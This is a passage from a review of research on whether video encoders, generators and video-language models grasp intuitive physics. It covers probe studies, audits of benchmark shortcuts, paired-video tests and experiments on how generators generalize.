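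Researchers also disagree about what a reaction to colour means. *Depth-Regularized JEPA World Models Learn More Transferable Representations* (2026) tests a version of LeWorldModel on outdoor robot videos and counts colour swaps, jumps in brightness, teleportation and reversed time as violations. A strong reaction to a colour change improves a model's result there but counts against it in the other two studies. A strong reaction to teleportation is also ambiguous, since it could come from motion statistics alone.

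## Do the models' internal features carry physical information?

In the crossed-support experiment, V-JEPA 2's surprise depended on the sphere's path, regardless of the platform below. The model's features may still have encoded the platform, because a surprise score averages the error over all the features and can hide information held in only a few. Suppose an encoder represents each video with three numbers. Two depend on texture and lighting, and the third is 1 for an impossible event and 0 for a possible one. The third number separates the videos perfectly, but differences in texture and lighting would obscure it in an average.

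A linear probe can find such a number. Researchers freeze the model, record its features h for videos labelled possible or impossible, and fit one weight w for each feature. The probe then computes

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

and classifies a video as impossible if the score is above zero. In the example, the weights (0, 0, 1) with b = −0.5 classify every video correctly. The researchers then test the probe on videos that they did not use to fit it.

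Physical differences seem to change V-JEPA 2's final features only slightly. Hristov and colleagues measured how far these features moved when they replaced a possible IntPhys 2 video with its impossible partner. The shift was 2 per cent of the typical distance between unrelated videos, compared with 8 per cent when they rotated a video's hue by 90 degrees.

A successful probe shows that the features contain information, not that the model uses it. The probe learns from labels how to weight the features, and the model's own predictor may weight them quite differently. For example, a probe trained on V-JEPA 2's features can identify with 98 per cent accuracy which of four colour treatments a video has received, but that alone doesn't show that the model's predictions depend on colour.

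### A small advantage on IntPhys 2

Hristov and colleagues fitted probes to V-JEPA 2, to VideoMAE 2 and to a baseline of 100 simple statistics per video, which summarize colours and the differences between frames. They used 114 pairs from 57 scenes and kept each scene entirely in either the training or the test data. Every video came in four versions: the original, one with rotated hues, one darkened and one with selected colours changed. These are the single-video accuracies:

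| Features | All four versions | Originals only |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 57.9% | 54.8% |
| VideoMAE 2 | 49.2% | 49.6% |
| Simple statistics | 50.0% | 51.8% |

Across all four versions, V-JEPA 2 scores 7.9 points higher than the simple statistics (95 per cent interval 4.1 to 11.8). On the originals, the lead is 3.1 points (−1.3 to 8.3), so V-JEPA 2 may have no advantage there.

Even the larger lead is provisional, because the analysis was post hoc and the intervals don't include the variation from refitting the probes. On the 38 scenes the researchers had used for development, V-JEPA 2 had no clear lead. The baseline is also easy to beat, since 100 numbers can hold little information about where in the picture a change occurs.

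### Was the information already in the input?

Video generators, which start from noise and remove it step by step, give much higher figures. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) ran this process backwards, from a real video to noise, to obtain a generator's internal features for that video. Probes on one generator, WAN-1.3B, classified single videos from IntPhys and InfLevel with an average accuracy of 81 per cent, against 71 per cent for a V-JEPA 2 model. Probes on the compressed video that the generators take as input scored 50 per cent. Esmati and colleagues concluded that the generator itself constructs the physical information.

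But a linear probe can miss information that the features contain. For example, a feature might rise by 1 in one impossible video, fall by 1 in another and stay constant in the possible ones. A linear probe on the change can't separate the impossible videos from the possible ones, because 0 lies between -1 and 1. Squaring the change first gives 1, 1 and 0, which a linear probe can separate.

*Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* applied this idea to the compressed input of Wan 2.1, where a plain linear probe fails. This produced the 78 per cent pairwise accuracy on IntPhys from the size of local frame changes, and adding the plain features raised it to 80 per cent. Pairs are easier than single videos, so these results do not show that the input matches the generator's 81 per cent. Still, the input did contain much of the information that had seemed to be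 missing, in the form of a motion cue.

The same paper questions the idea that generators "know more than they show". A generator computes its output from its internal features, so a probe may do better on the features only because the information is easier to extract there. The paper tested models that generate human movement from text and estimate the finished movement at every step. When all probes were tuned equally well, giving them an internal layer in addition to that estimate improved predictions of balance and flight by at most 0.01 on a scale with a maximum of 1. The exception was how fast a jumping body falls. A fifth of the way through generation, the internal layers of one model improved this prediction by about 0.08, but the gain faded in later steps as predictions from the estimate alone improved.

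### Where plausibility becomes readable

Joseph and colleagues fitted probes to every layer of V-JEPA 2, using labelled IntPhys videos. Accuracy was close to 50 per cent in the early layers, jumped to between 85 and 95 per cent about a third of the way through the network, peaked in the middle and then declined. The ability to distinguish shuffled from ordered videos appears at the same depth as the jump, as does direction of motion, whereas speed is readable from the start. Object counting and image classification do not show a similar jump.

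The plausibility probes and the motion probes rely on largely different combinations of features. The plausibility probes' overlap was 7 to 13 per cent with direction and under 3 per cent with speed, about what random combinations would give. If they detected impossible events from an unusual direction or speed, the overlap should be higher.

This is good evidence against the simplest motion cue, but it doesn't rule out others. The possible and impossible videos diverge at a single frame, and a model could have separate features that detect sudden breaks. The change in image noise that Villar-Corrales and colleagues found in impossible IntPhys videos is another possible cue.

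### Does the order of the frames matter?

*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* compared linear probes with two stronger kinds, a small neural network and an attention probe that can relate features from different moments. Under the paper's strict scoring of IntPhys 2, chance is about 17 per cent. V-JEPA 2 scored 39 per cent with the linear probe and 66 per cent with the attention probe, while VideoMAE went from 31 to 74 per cent, the best result. VideoMAE's successor, which was at chance in Hristov and colleagues' comparison, reached 51 per cent with a linear probe in this one. The studies differ in their scoring, training data and choice of layers, so neither study's ranking of the two model families is secure.

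The attention probe can do some of the computation itself, so its success says less about what the model had already worked out. As a check, the researchers kept the trained probes and changed the test videos, either by shuffling the frames or by repeating a single frame throughout. These are the attention probe's scores on IntPhys 2:

| Model | Normal | Shuffled | Single frame |
|---|---|---|---|
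| V-JEPA | 67% | 39% | 16% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 78% | 55% | 18% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 61% | 61% | 16% |
| VideoMAE | 76% | 53% | 18% |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 63% | 47% | 20% |
| LTX-Video | 43% | 18% | 8% |

The table shows one training run on 51 test scenes, so each scene changes the score by about two percentage points. V-JEPA 2's 78 per cent came from a lucky run, as its average was 66 per cent.

A single frame is clearly not enough. But five of the six models stayed far above chance when the frames were shuffled, which destroys every trajectory, and V-JEPA 2.1 did no worse than before. The probe may be comparing frames without regard to their order. A shuffled video of a vanishing ball still contains frames with the ball and frames without it, so the probe could get information about object permanence without following the ball.

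Order mattered more on Minimal Video Pairs, a benchmark of nearly identical videos with opposite answers. The researchers reduced the benchmark to plausibility judgements. V-JEPA's attention probe got both videos right in 95 per cent of pairs, and in 72 per cent after shuffling.

The researchers also retrained the attention probes on randomly assigned labels, and accuracy fell to about chance. This shows only that the probes need informative labels. The researchers take it as evidence that the probes had not learned artefacts of the dataset, but an artefact that accompanies the true labels would also become useless once the labels are random.

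### From present to used

To find out whether a model uses information, researchers have to change something inside it and see what else changes. Joseph and colleagues did part of this by blocking attention between nearby parts of the video in the layers where plausibility becomes readable:

| Attention blocked | Direction (R²) | IntPhys accuracy | Image classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
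| Nearby moments | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Close in both space and time | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

Blocking nearby moments removed the plausibility information but left the direction information mostly intact. Blocking a small neighbourhood in space and time removed almost all the direction information, yet plausibility stayed above chance. The plausibility signal therefore depends on comparing neighbouring moments and is not simply a by-product of direction. Both a detector of abrupt change and a model of persisting objects would need that comparison.

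This experiment still measured a probe's accuracy, not the model's own prediction. In a test closer to actual use, Joseph and colleagues trained a new predictor on each layer's features and measured its surprise on IntPhys. The middle layers gave the best results, which suggests that a predictor can benefit from the information there. The predictor for the earliest layer also did well, although linear probes had found almost nothing at that depth. Presumably the predictor computed the missing information itself.

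For the released V-JEPA 2, the link from features to surprise looks weak. In the falling-sphere scenes, Hristov and colleagues tried to predict the difference in surprise between impossible and possible videos. The experimental conditions and simple visual statistics explained about 77.1 per cent of the variation in that difference, and adding the distances between the model's features raised this only to 77.4 per cent. They summarized the features in only one way, so other links remain possible.

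### The shape of a path through feature space

Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026), in *GEOPHYS*, dispensed with the video model altogether. They passed each frame separately through an image encoder that had never been trained on video and averaged its features over the picture. Each frame becomes a point z, and the video becomes a path from point to point. With the step from one frame to the next written as vₜ = zₜ₊₁ − zₜ, they computed five quantities:

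- Speed variation: the standard deviation of the step lengths.
- Curvature: the average angle between one step and the next.
- Angle consistency: the standard deviation of those angles, so a high value means an inconsistent path.
- Acceleration: the average squared length of vₜ₊₁ − vₜ.
- Prediction residual: how far each point lies from a linear prediction based on the points before it.

A path through (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0) and (2, 1) has three steps, each of length 1, so its speed variation is zero. It goes straight and then turns 90 degrees, which gives a curvature of 45 degrees and an acceleration of (0 + 2) / 2 = 1.

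The hypothesis is that natural events produce smooth paths and physical violations disrupt them. Each encoder uses the quantity that worked best for it, and the video with the higher value counts as impossible. The method needs no labels to judge a pair, although the researchers used labelled videos to choose the quantities and layers. These are its pairwise accuracies on IntPhys 2 and on LikePhys, a set of 650 simulated pairs that includes falling balls, cloth, fluids and shadows:

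| Method | LikePhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Four encoders, each alone | 77.6–80.8% | 58.8–61.7% |
| Majority vote of the four | 90.9% | 77.5% |
| Most confident of the four | 98.3% | 93.3% |
| Linear probe on one encoder's features | 62.4% | 55.5% |

The 93.3 per cent score would nearly equal human performance, but it is hard to reconcile with the encoders' individual scores. If four encoders are each right about 60 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, at least one is right on about 97 per cent of pairs. To score 93.3 per cent, the rule would have to pick a correct encoder almost every time there is one, based only on how extreme its value is. On 18 further pairs from neuroscience experiments, the rule was right every time, although no single encoder was right on more than 11. This pattern would appear if a pair counted as correct whenever any encoder got it right.

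The individual IntPhys 2 scores are uncertain too. Internò and colleagues list one encoder, VOneNet, at 61.7 per cent overall but between 50.0 and 52.9 per cent at every level of difficulty, which is inconsistent because an average can't be higher than every score in it. They also chose the layers for IntPhys 2 by comparing layers on IntPhys 2 itself, which favours the method. The LikePhys results for single encoders are much stronger.

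### The comparison with brain recordings

Internò and colleagues also compared their measures with EEG recordings of 16 people from Balaban and colleagues (2024). The recorded signal grows with the number of objects a person holds in visual memory. In one impossible video, one object goes behind a screen and two come out. In another, two objects go behind the screen and one comes out.

After the objects reappeared, the brain signal and one encoder's speed measure were both higher than in the possible version if an object had been added, and lower if one had vanished. The differences in the speed measure were statistically significant with seven newly rendered pairs of each kind (p = 0.004 and p = 0.026).

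A measure of implausibility should rise in both cases, but the encoder's measure rose when two objects were visible and fell when one was, so it seems to track how much is moving in the picture. While the objects were hidden, the brain signal stayed high, as it should if people remember the objects, but the encoder's measure fell towards zero. The encoder processes each frame separately, so it cannot retain information about a hidden object.

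### Physics in the features or motion in the benchmarks?

Path geometry plausibly reflects physics. On LikePhys, impossible videos had more sharply curved paths at all 57 combinations of encoder and layer that Internò and colleagues tested. The violations involved very different materials, so a single visual artefact is not an obvious explanation. Using curvature to choose among 16 generated continuations of a filmed scene also raised one generator's score for similarity to the real continuation from 50.0 to 64.5. Real objects often move smoothly, and a feature space that makes this smoothness easy to measure contains some useful information about the physical world.

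The case for a motion cue is stronger. VOneNet reached 77.6 per cent on LikePhys with a first layer of fixed edge filters, which encode no learned information about objects. Step lengths, turning angles and accelerations are the same when a video runs backwards, so they can't distinguish a vase breaking from one reassembling itself. The generated videos that the method selected contained less than half as much motion as the unselected ones, which suggests that it favours calm scenes. Internò and colleagues call the link between geometry and plausibility "purely statistical" and do not claim that the encoders represent physics.

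This doesn't show that V-JEPA 2 relies on the same cue, but it raises the standard for probe results. On IntPhys, a probe that scores 80 per cent on pairs does no better than a baseline that uses local frame changes. V-JEPA 2's middle layers do better, at 85 to 95 per cent, but their margin over that baseline is far smaller than their margin over chance. On IntPhys 2, simple statistics fail, so V-JEPA 2's 57.9 per cent is harder to attribute to them, but the effect is very small.

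Probes on the falling-sphere videos would be more informative. In those videos, neither the sphere's path nor the platform is enough on its own to tell whether the event is plausible, so a linear probe could succeed only if the features already combined the two. Hristov and colleagues tested the surprise score on these videos but did not fit a plausibility probe to them.

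## Can questions about physical videos be answered without the physics?

A video-language model answers in words, so it can be right for reasons that have little to do with the video. If it is asked what happens to a glass that rolls off a table, and the options are that the glass breaks, floats or turns into a plate, it can choose correctly without the video. With more plausible options, it can answer from a single frame of broken glass, or from an unordered set of frames that show the glass both whole and broken. It needs the frames in order only for a question such as whether the glass cracked before or after it landed.

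Researchers measure each of these routes by removing the rest of the information. According to the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), the usual baselines give a model only the text, a single frame, shuffled frames or a restricted part of the video. If accuracy barely falls, the test doesn't require the missing information. A model that can answer from the text alone may still use the video when it has one, so this result is about the test rather than the model.

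### An audit of 115 benchmarks

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Index*, applied such baselines to 115 multiple-choice video benchmarks, with about 300 questions from most of them. Their "attackers", mostly language models, receive more information at each level:

1. Options: the answer choices without the question.
2. Text: the question and the choices.
3. Other items: the answers to other questions in the benchmark.
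4. Frame: a single frame, or a one-sentence caption for each of 32 frames.
5. Order: 32 shuffled frames, or only a tenth of the video.

A benchmark "breaks" at the first level where an attacker comes within 5 percentage points of a reference model. The reference model is Gemini 3.5 Flash, which usually sees 32 frames in order. Of the 115 benchmarks, 17 broke on the options alone, 13 on the text, 5 on other items, 27 at the frame level and 15 at the order level. The remaining 38 did not break. Benchmarks of spatial and physical understanding were most vulnerable to attacks on the options and on the order of the frames.

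Multiple-choice options can reveal the answer through small differences in style. On ExAct, a benchmark about assessing physical skills, Claude Opus 5 chose the right option in 240 of 300 items without seeing the question or the video. In one item about a basketball shot, the right option was the only one that said "participant" instead of "player".

The table shows the audit's percentage accuracies for six benchmarks about physical events, causes or the order of events. The last column shows how much of the ordered-video accuracy remained after shuffling. For three benchmarks, the audit lists two different scores for 32 frames, and the table includes both.

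| Benchmark | Chance | Text only | One frame | Captions | 32 frames | Kept after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys 2 (possible or impossible) | 50 | 48.7 | 47.7 | 52.3 | 57.0 or 64.3 | 102% |
| ContPhy (fluids and soft objects) | 40 | 33.1 | 47.2 | 33.7 | 55.8 | 88% |
| CAViAR (causes of accidents) | 32 | 45.3 | 72.7 | 71.3 | 77.7 | 99% |
| COVER (counterfactuals) | 31 | 57.2 | 56.8 | 60.3 | 59.2 or 62.9 | 98% |
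| Causal2Needles (causes in long videos) | 25 | 57.3 | 58.7 | 60.3 | 63.7 | 104% |
| TimeBlind (order and timing) | about 50 | 47.5 | 49.2 | 60.8 | 70.9 or 82.3 | 61% |

The causal benchmarks are the easiest to answer without watching the video. Models score nearly as high on COVER and Causal2Needles with only the text as they do with the full video, and nearly as high on CAViAR with one frame. A question about why something happened often describes the event, so a model can guess a likely cause from general knowledge. Text alone is much less effective on ContPhy and IntPhys 2.

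IntPhys 2 also shows a weakness in the breaking rule. If the reference model scores 57.0 per cent, an attacker needs only 52.0 to break the benchmark, and answering from the captions gave 52.3. With 300 yes-or-no questions, a guesser's score has a standard deviation of 2.9 points, so 52.3 is no evidence of a shortcut. The benchmark would break because the reference model does poorly on it. Song and colleagues note that option-level breaks are especially common where the reference model is close to chance.

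The shuffling figures have a similar problem because they are ratios of raw accuracies. Across the 51 benchmarks with complete results at the order level, accuracy with shuffled frames was a median of 96 per cent of full-video accuracy. But a model that guesses would keep 100 per cent of its accuracy after shuffling. On ContPhy, the model kept 88 per cent, but its accuracy fell from 55.8 per cent to about 49, which removed roughly two fifths of its lead over chance, and on TimeBlind shuffling removed the whole lead.

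Knowing the answers to other questions can also inflate scores on physical benchmarks. In the audit's samples, PhysicalAI and PAI-Bench-U share 191 near-identical questions. The strongest attacker scored 57 points above chance on each when it had access to the answers from other benchmarks, compared with 12 points when it had only earlier items from the same benchmark. A model trained on one of these benchmarks could therefore do well on the other from memory.

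### What remains after removing the easy questions

Song and colleagues also used the attacks to build a harder test. They started with about 380,000 multiple-choice questions, removed those that small models could answer by the routes above, and kept 840 of the hardest whose answers Claude Opus 5 could verify in the frames. On the quarter of these questions that concern spatial and physical matters, Claude Opus 5 scored 46.7 per cent with a fixed set of frames and 69.1 per cent with tools to choose, crop and enlarge frames. GPT-6 Astra scored 80.4 per cent with tools. Without the video, Claude Opus 5 scored 21 to 25 per cent on the whole test, and GPT-6 Astra scored 19 per cent.

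The tested shortcuts can't explain such a large gain from the video, so recent models extract the relevant information from many of these clips. But the category includes questions about room layout as well as questions about what objects do.

In one of the 840 items, the video contradicts what viewers would expect. A butterfly sits beside its empty chrysalis, and then the clip runs backwards until only the intact chrysalis is left. The question asks which transformation takes place. All nine open models in the comparison answered that the insect turns into a butterfly, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 correctly answered that the butterfly turns back. Claude Opus 5 was wrong with fixed frames and right with tools, so its answer depended on how it could inspect the video. *From Priors to Perception* (2026) describes a test made up of such conflicts, with 168 pairs of videos. Its two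 tasks are to judge whether a video is physically valid and to say whether a named event took place, however unlikely it seems.

### Minimal Video Pairs

Removing easy questions works only against the shortcut-based models that the researchers tried. The alternative is to pair questions so that a whole class of shortcuts fails by design. *A Shortcut-aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (Krojer, Komeili et al., 2025) does this with about 55,000 questions. Each video is paired with a nearly identical one that has the same question but the opposite correct answer. For example, a hand might put a cup to the left of a plate in one video and to the right in the other. A model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both videos.

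The videos come from nine existing collections. Meta FAIR, the Meta laboratory that released the benchmark, states on its public *Leaderboard* that the pairing was automatic. Almost half of the questions concern a robot arm moving objects. About a fifth concern intuitive physics and collisions, with videos from IntPhys, InfLevel, GRASP and CLEVRER.

Each question has two possible answers, so a model that guesses at random is right for both videos 25 per cent of the time. A model that uses only the text scores zero, because the question is the same for both videos and the model gives the same answer twice, which is right for only one of them. A model that relies on something the two videos share, such as the objects on the table, also scores zero.

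In June 2025, the best open model scored 40.2 per cent, while people scored 92.9 per cent. Very different kinds of behaviour could produce a score of 40 per cent, as these invented cases show:

| Model's behaviour | Single questions right | Both right |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses every answer | 50% | 25% |
| Uses only the text | 50% | 0% |
| Can tell a fifth of the pairs apart, guesses on the rest | 60% | 40% |
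| Can tell two fifths of the pairs apart, gives the same answer to both videos in the rest | 70% | 40% |

The best open model may therefore have distinguished only a fifth of the pairs, or about two fifths if it had a strong bias on the others. Its score on single questions would help show which is true. The result is also a poor guide to what current systems can do, because it dates from mid-2025 and covers only open models.

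Pairing cancels only the cues that both videos share. For example, the change in image noise in IntPhys's impossible videos could survive in the part of Minimal Video Pairs that uses those videos. The rule also doesn't make the order of events essential, since the V-JEPA probe in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* still got 72 per cent of the pairs right when the frames were shuffled.

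*TimeBlind* (2026) closes this second gap with pairs of videos that have the same static content and differ only in timing or order. The best of more than 20 models distinguished both videos in 48.2 per cent of its 600 instances, compared with 98.2 per cent for people. The paper concludes that leading models rely heavily on static visual shortcuts, but the score alone doesn't show this. Each instance has four combinations of video and question, and if all four answers must be right, a model that gets 83 per cent of single questions right, with its errors spread at random, would also score about 48 per cent. The audit's figures suggest that at least some of these errors are ordinary mistakes, since accuracy on single questions was well above chance when models saw the frames in order and about at chance when they saw only one frame.

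### Right answers with the wrong objects

Another approach keeps the whole video and checks whether a model that answers correctly can also identify what the answer depends on. Bagdonaviciute and Vineet (2025) did this for Physion and its successor, Physion++, in *Physics Knowledge in Frontier Models*. The main question is whether a moving object will reach a goal, such as whether a cone will roll through a hole in a wall and onto a yellow mat. They added three perception questions, about the moving object, the goal, and anything that hides the object or affects its path. Two physics questions test whether the model can predict the motion and describe how the objects are arranged.

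The table shows how often six models answered the main question correctly when the video stopped before the outcome. The last column gives the share of those correct answers for which the model also passed all five extra questions.

| Model | Perception: passed | Perception: failed | Physics: passed | Physics: failed | All five passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.0% | 54.4% | 56.3% | 54.4% | 20.6% |
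| o1 | 54.1% | 50.8% | 60.1% | 48.6% | 18.2% |
| VideoLLaVA-7B | 49.7% | 52.2% | 58.0% | 49.2% | 7.9% |
| VideoLLaVA-NeXT-7B | 39.0% | 36.5% | 38.4% | 36.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.9% | 49.5% | 48.0% | 51.7% | 9.3% |
| InternVL-4B | 46.9% | 49.2% | 47.8% | 48.9% | 6.4% |

Models were almost equally accurate whether or not they identified the relevant objects. But o1 and VideoLLaVA-7B were more accurate when they passed the physics questions, by 11.5 and 8.8 points respectively. Bagdonaviciute and Vineet conclude that the models often succeed through shortcuts instead of understanding.

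Luck explains most of this at least as well as a shortcut does. The main question has two possible answers, so a useful shortcut should raise accuracy clearly above 50 per cent, but most of the scores are near that level. A model that knew the answer to a tenth of the questions and guessed the rest would score 55 per cent, and 45 of those 55 points would come from lucky guesses, unrelated to what it saw. The study is good evidence that a right answer from these models, which are now old, is a poor guide to what they perceived, but it is weaker evidence that they had found a cue.

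For CLEVRER, the two researchers used counterfactual questions as the main test and compared them with descriptive questions, which ask about what is visible. GPT-4o got 59.1 per cent of the descriptive questions right when it answered all the counterfactual questions correctly, and 54.1 per cent when it answered them all incorrectly. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the figures were 58.6 and 58.7 per cent.

CLEVRER's counterfactual questions do contain a shortcut. *Beyond Perceptual Shortcuts* (2026) classified 12,191 of 18,473 (66 per cent) as having an answer directly observable in the video. Suppose a question asks whether a cube would still hit a cylinder if the red ball were missing. If the ball plays no part in that collision, a model can answer by reporting that the cube hit the cylinder. *Beyond Perceptual Shortcuts* trained a model on these questions to take the shortcut. A model that relied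 on it should do better on counterfactuals when it describes the video well, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B and most of the other models showed no clear pattern of this kind.

### What, when and where

Osmanli, Cheng and Gong (2026), in *Grounding Video Reasoning in Physical Signals*, tested models on 1,560 clips of cooking, handling objects and traffic. For each clip, a model had to name the physical event and give evidence for its answer: the event's start and end times, and a box drawn around where it happened. The researchers asked about each event in three wordings. They also tested each clip with its frames shuffled, with the picture blurred and grey, and with half its frames replaced by black ones.

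Across the ten models tested, locating the event in space was the weakest part of the answer. Models generally scored highest when the question used the language of physics and lowest with a neutral template, although some depended on the wording much more than others. This fits the idea that a question about a "collision" already narrows the answer. But the target answers also differed between wordings, with a longer description for the physics version, so some of the difference in scores could come from the marking.

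The combined score is less strict than its description. If a, t and s are the scores for naming, timing and location, each between 0 and 1, it is in essence

LGM = −(1/3) [log(1 − a) + log(1 − t) + log(1 − s)]

Osmanli and colleagues write that the total score is high only if all three parts are strong. But a model that scores 0.9 for naming and zero for timing and location gets 0.77, while a model that scores 0.5 on all three gets 0.69. The separate scores are therefore much more useful than the total.

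The results on shuffled videos are also hard to interpret, because the correct start and end times stay the same after shuffling even though the frames that show the event are now scattered through the clip. A model that found those frames would get a poor timing score, but the score of a model that always named the middle of the clip would not change. Some scores rose when the video was degraded, mostly where the original score was low. Random variation would produce the same pattern, since a score near zero has little room to fall. The location labels add some noise too, because a detection program drew the boxes and people checked about 120 of the records.

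### When the information is there but the answer is wrong

A model can also fail in the opposite way, answering badly although part of it holds the relevant information. GRASP, a benchmark that Jassim and colleagues designed for language models, provides an example. People score about 80 per cent on its plausibility questions. *Pixels to Principles* (Ballout, Jassim and Bruni, 2025) tested three families of open models with up to 78 billion parameters and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. None scored above 54 per cent.

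They then trained small classifiers, similar to linear probes but with one extra layer, on the open models' internal features. On GRASP, features from the vision encoder carried information about whether a video was possible. In the language model's features, the different physical concepts were harder to tell apart. Ballout and colleagues conclude that the main problem is the connection between vision and language. On IntPhys 2, the classifiers were at chance at every stage, so the vision encoder seems not to have captured whether those videos were possible.

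A low score can therefore mislead as much as a high one, and scores also depend on how the question is asked. GRASP includes simple questions about colour, shape and movement. One is about the direction in which an object moves and has four possible answers. Qwen 2.5 VL, with 72 billion parameters, got 52.5 per cent of the direction questions right when it answered freely and 41.7 per cent when it first described the video. When the researchers instead compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the possible answers, it got 99.4 per cent, so the other two methods understated how often it could identify the direction.

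Asking about plausibility in the same three ways left the overall scores poor but changed the results of some individual tests. InternVL 2.5 scored 97.7 per cent on GRASP's test of gravity and support when it described the video first. Support was also the property on which V-JEPA did best.

The classifier results don't show what information the language models failed to use. The classifiers were trained on videos labelled possible or impossible, while the language models were only asked a question. GRASP also doesn't match its videos to cancel single-frame cues, as IntPhys does. The vision encoders may have captured information about support and solidity, or only a visual difference that happens to correlate with the labels in GRASP's 16 scenes. Training the classifiers on some scenes and testing them on others would help distinguish these two possibilities.

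## Do models that predict or generate outcomes follow laws or familiar examples?

Some tests stop a scene before its outcome and require the model to predict what happens next. The model never sees the ending, so a sudden jump or vanished object there can't reveal the answer. But the model can still predict correctly by recalling how similar scenes ended, which fails only when a new scene looks familiar but ends differently.

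### Block towers and PHYRE

In the simplest prediction task, a system sees a picture of a block tower and predicts whether it will fall. It can do this without simulating the fall, because a tower stands if, at every level, the centre of mass of the blocks above lies over the block supporting them. Suppose a tower has three equal blocks, each 10 centimetres wide, and each upper block is shifted 4 centimetres sideways from the one below. If both shifts are to the right, the centre of mass of the upper two blocks is 6 centimetres from the middle of the bottom block, which is past its edge, so the tower falls. If the top block is shifted back to the left instead, the distance is only 2 centimetres and the tower stands. A system that checks only how far each block overhangs the one below would give the same answer for both towers. A system that computes the centre of mass uses causal structure,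 even though it doesn't simulate the fall.

In PHYRE, the outcome usually depends on a chain of falls and collisions. Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Learning Mechanisms in Physical Reasoning*, tested whether predicting this chain helps. They compared classifiers that judge from the opening picture whether a placement of the red ball will work with systems that first predict the motion. The benchmark has 25 puzzle templates with 100 variations each, and its score gives more weight to early successes:

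AUCCESS = Σ ωₖsₖ / Σ ωₖ, where ωₖ = log(k + 1) − log(k)

Here sₖ is the percentage of puzzles solved within k attempts, and k runs from 1 to 100. A system that solved every puzzle on its second attempt would score 85, and one that always needed eight attempts would score 55.

| System | Input | Familiar templates | New templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPIN, which predicts object motion | Opening picture and object positions | 85.5 | 50.9 |
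| ViT, an image classifier | Opening picture | 84.2 | 56.3 |
| TimeSformer, a video classifier | Opening picture | 73.5 | 46.0 |
| TimeSformer | Opening picture and three predicted frames | 75.2 | 46.4 |
| TimeSformer | Four frames from the simulator | 86.8 | 73.8 |
| TimeSformer | Eight frames from the simulator | 96.6 | 94.2 |

The plain image classifier nearly matched RPIN on familiar templates and beat it on new ones. This result partly reflects the choice of network, since ViT and TimeSformer score 10 points apart when both are given only the opening picture. In the cleaner comparison, within TimeSformer, the predicted frames added almost nothing. Training the frame predictor separately more than halved its error on new templates, yet the puzzle scores fell to 64.9 and 44.3. Li and colleagues conclude that inaccurate predictions don't help, and that a system trained on both tasks together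 ends up basing its answers on the opening picture.

Frames from the simulator helped a lot, but eight frames taken one second apart may already show whether the green object reached its target. The last row could therefore measure how easy it is to recognize a result more than how useful it is to predict one.

A good PHYRE score is thus no evidence that a system simulates events, but it doesn't show that the system ignores physics either. ViT's map of promising ball positions closely resembled the true one, and a classifier may have learned useful relations, such as where a ball must land to knock something over. The classifier's score fell from 84 to 56 on new templates, which suggests that much of what it learned was specific to the training puzzles, though RPIN's score fell even further.

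### Imitating the nearest training example

*How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) reports the first controlled test of whether video generators learn laws of motion. The researchers trained generators on simulated two-dimensional videos of a ball rolling at constant speed, two balls colliding, or a ball falling in an arc. Each model received three frames, enough to determine the speed, and generated the rest. The researchers then located the balls by colour and compared their speeds with the simulator's.

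For the rolling ball, a large model trained on 3 million videos had an average speed error of 0.012 within the training range of speeds and sizes. Measurement error alone accounts for 0.010. Outside that range the error was 0.427, although the ball only had to keep moving at the same speed. More training data did not reliably reduce the error outside the range. A smaller model's error there was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

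When Kang and colleagues left a wide band of middle speeds out of the training set, balls that started at those speeds drifted towards the slow or fast speeds the model had seen. With a narrower gap, the model mostly interpolated correctly. In another experiment, a model trained only on fast balls moving right made slow balls speed up. After the researchers added mirrored videos to the training set, a slow ball sometimes reversed direction partway through.

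Kang and colleagues call this case-based generalization, meaning that the model copies the closest training example. The reversals fit this description only loosely. A slow ball moving right is closer in velocity to a fast ball moving right than to a fast ball moving left, so "closest" must depend on something besides velocity.

To find out which properties most influence a model's output, researchers trained a model on red balls and blue squares, then had it continue videos that began with blue balls or red squares. In all 1,400 cases the object kept its colour and changed its shape, so a blue ball became a blue square. In similar tests of other properties, colour was consistently the most influential, followed by size, speed and shape.

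Every object in the training videos kept its shape, so a model that had learned this as a general rule would not have turned balls into squares. The order may depend more on how many pixels each change affects than on physics, since changing an object's colour alters all its pixels, while replacing a square with a ball of the same width alters only about a fifth of them.

The models did better at combining familiar elements. Using the PHYRE simulator, Kang and colleagues created scenes that each contained four of eight object types, and reserved 10 of the 70 possible combinations for testing. People judged 67 per cent of the generated test videos physically abnormal when training had covered 6 combinations, 18 per cent when it had covered 30, and 10 per cent when it had covered 60. The number of training videos also rose tenfold, but variety probably mattered more, since only 2 to 3 per cent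 of videos of familiar combinations were abnormal at every level.

Kang and colleagues conclude from these findings that scale alone isn't enough for a generator to discover physical laws. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2026) cites the same study as a sign that video models can acquire laws with enough data. The results on new combinations give that view some support, but the results on new speeds don't.

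### Newer generators

Commercial generators learn from so much video that researchers rarely know what lies outside their training range. *PhysicsLENS* (Milkey, Sagar and colleagues, 2026) instead varied the physics described in the text prompt, while giving four generators the same opening picture of a robot and the same task. In one prompt, an ordinary teapot contained liquid as thick as molasses. A model that relies on appearance would show it pouring like water.

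People rated 47 of the 119 videos with such hidden properties as mostly or fully plausible, but 34 of those 47 did not reflect the stated property. For example, all four generators produced a plausible pour that did not look viscous. MAGI generated 21 of the 34, partly because its robot often barely moved, and a nearly still video violates few physical laws. Excluding MAGI, 13 of the 26 plausible videos did not reflect the property.

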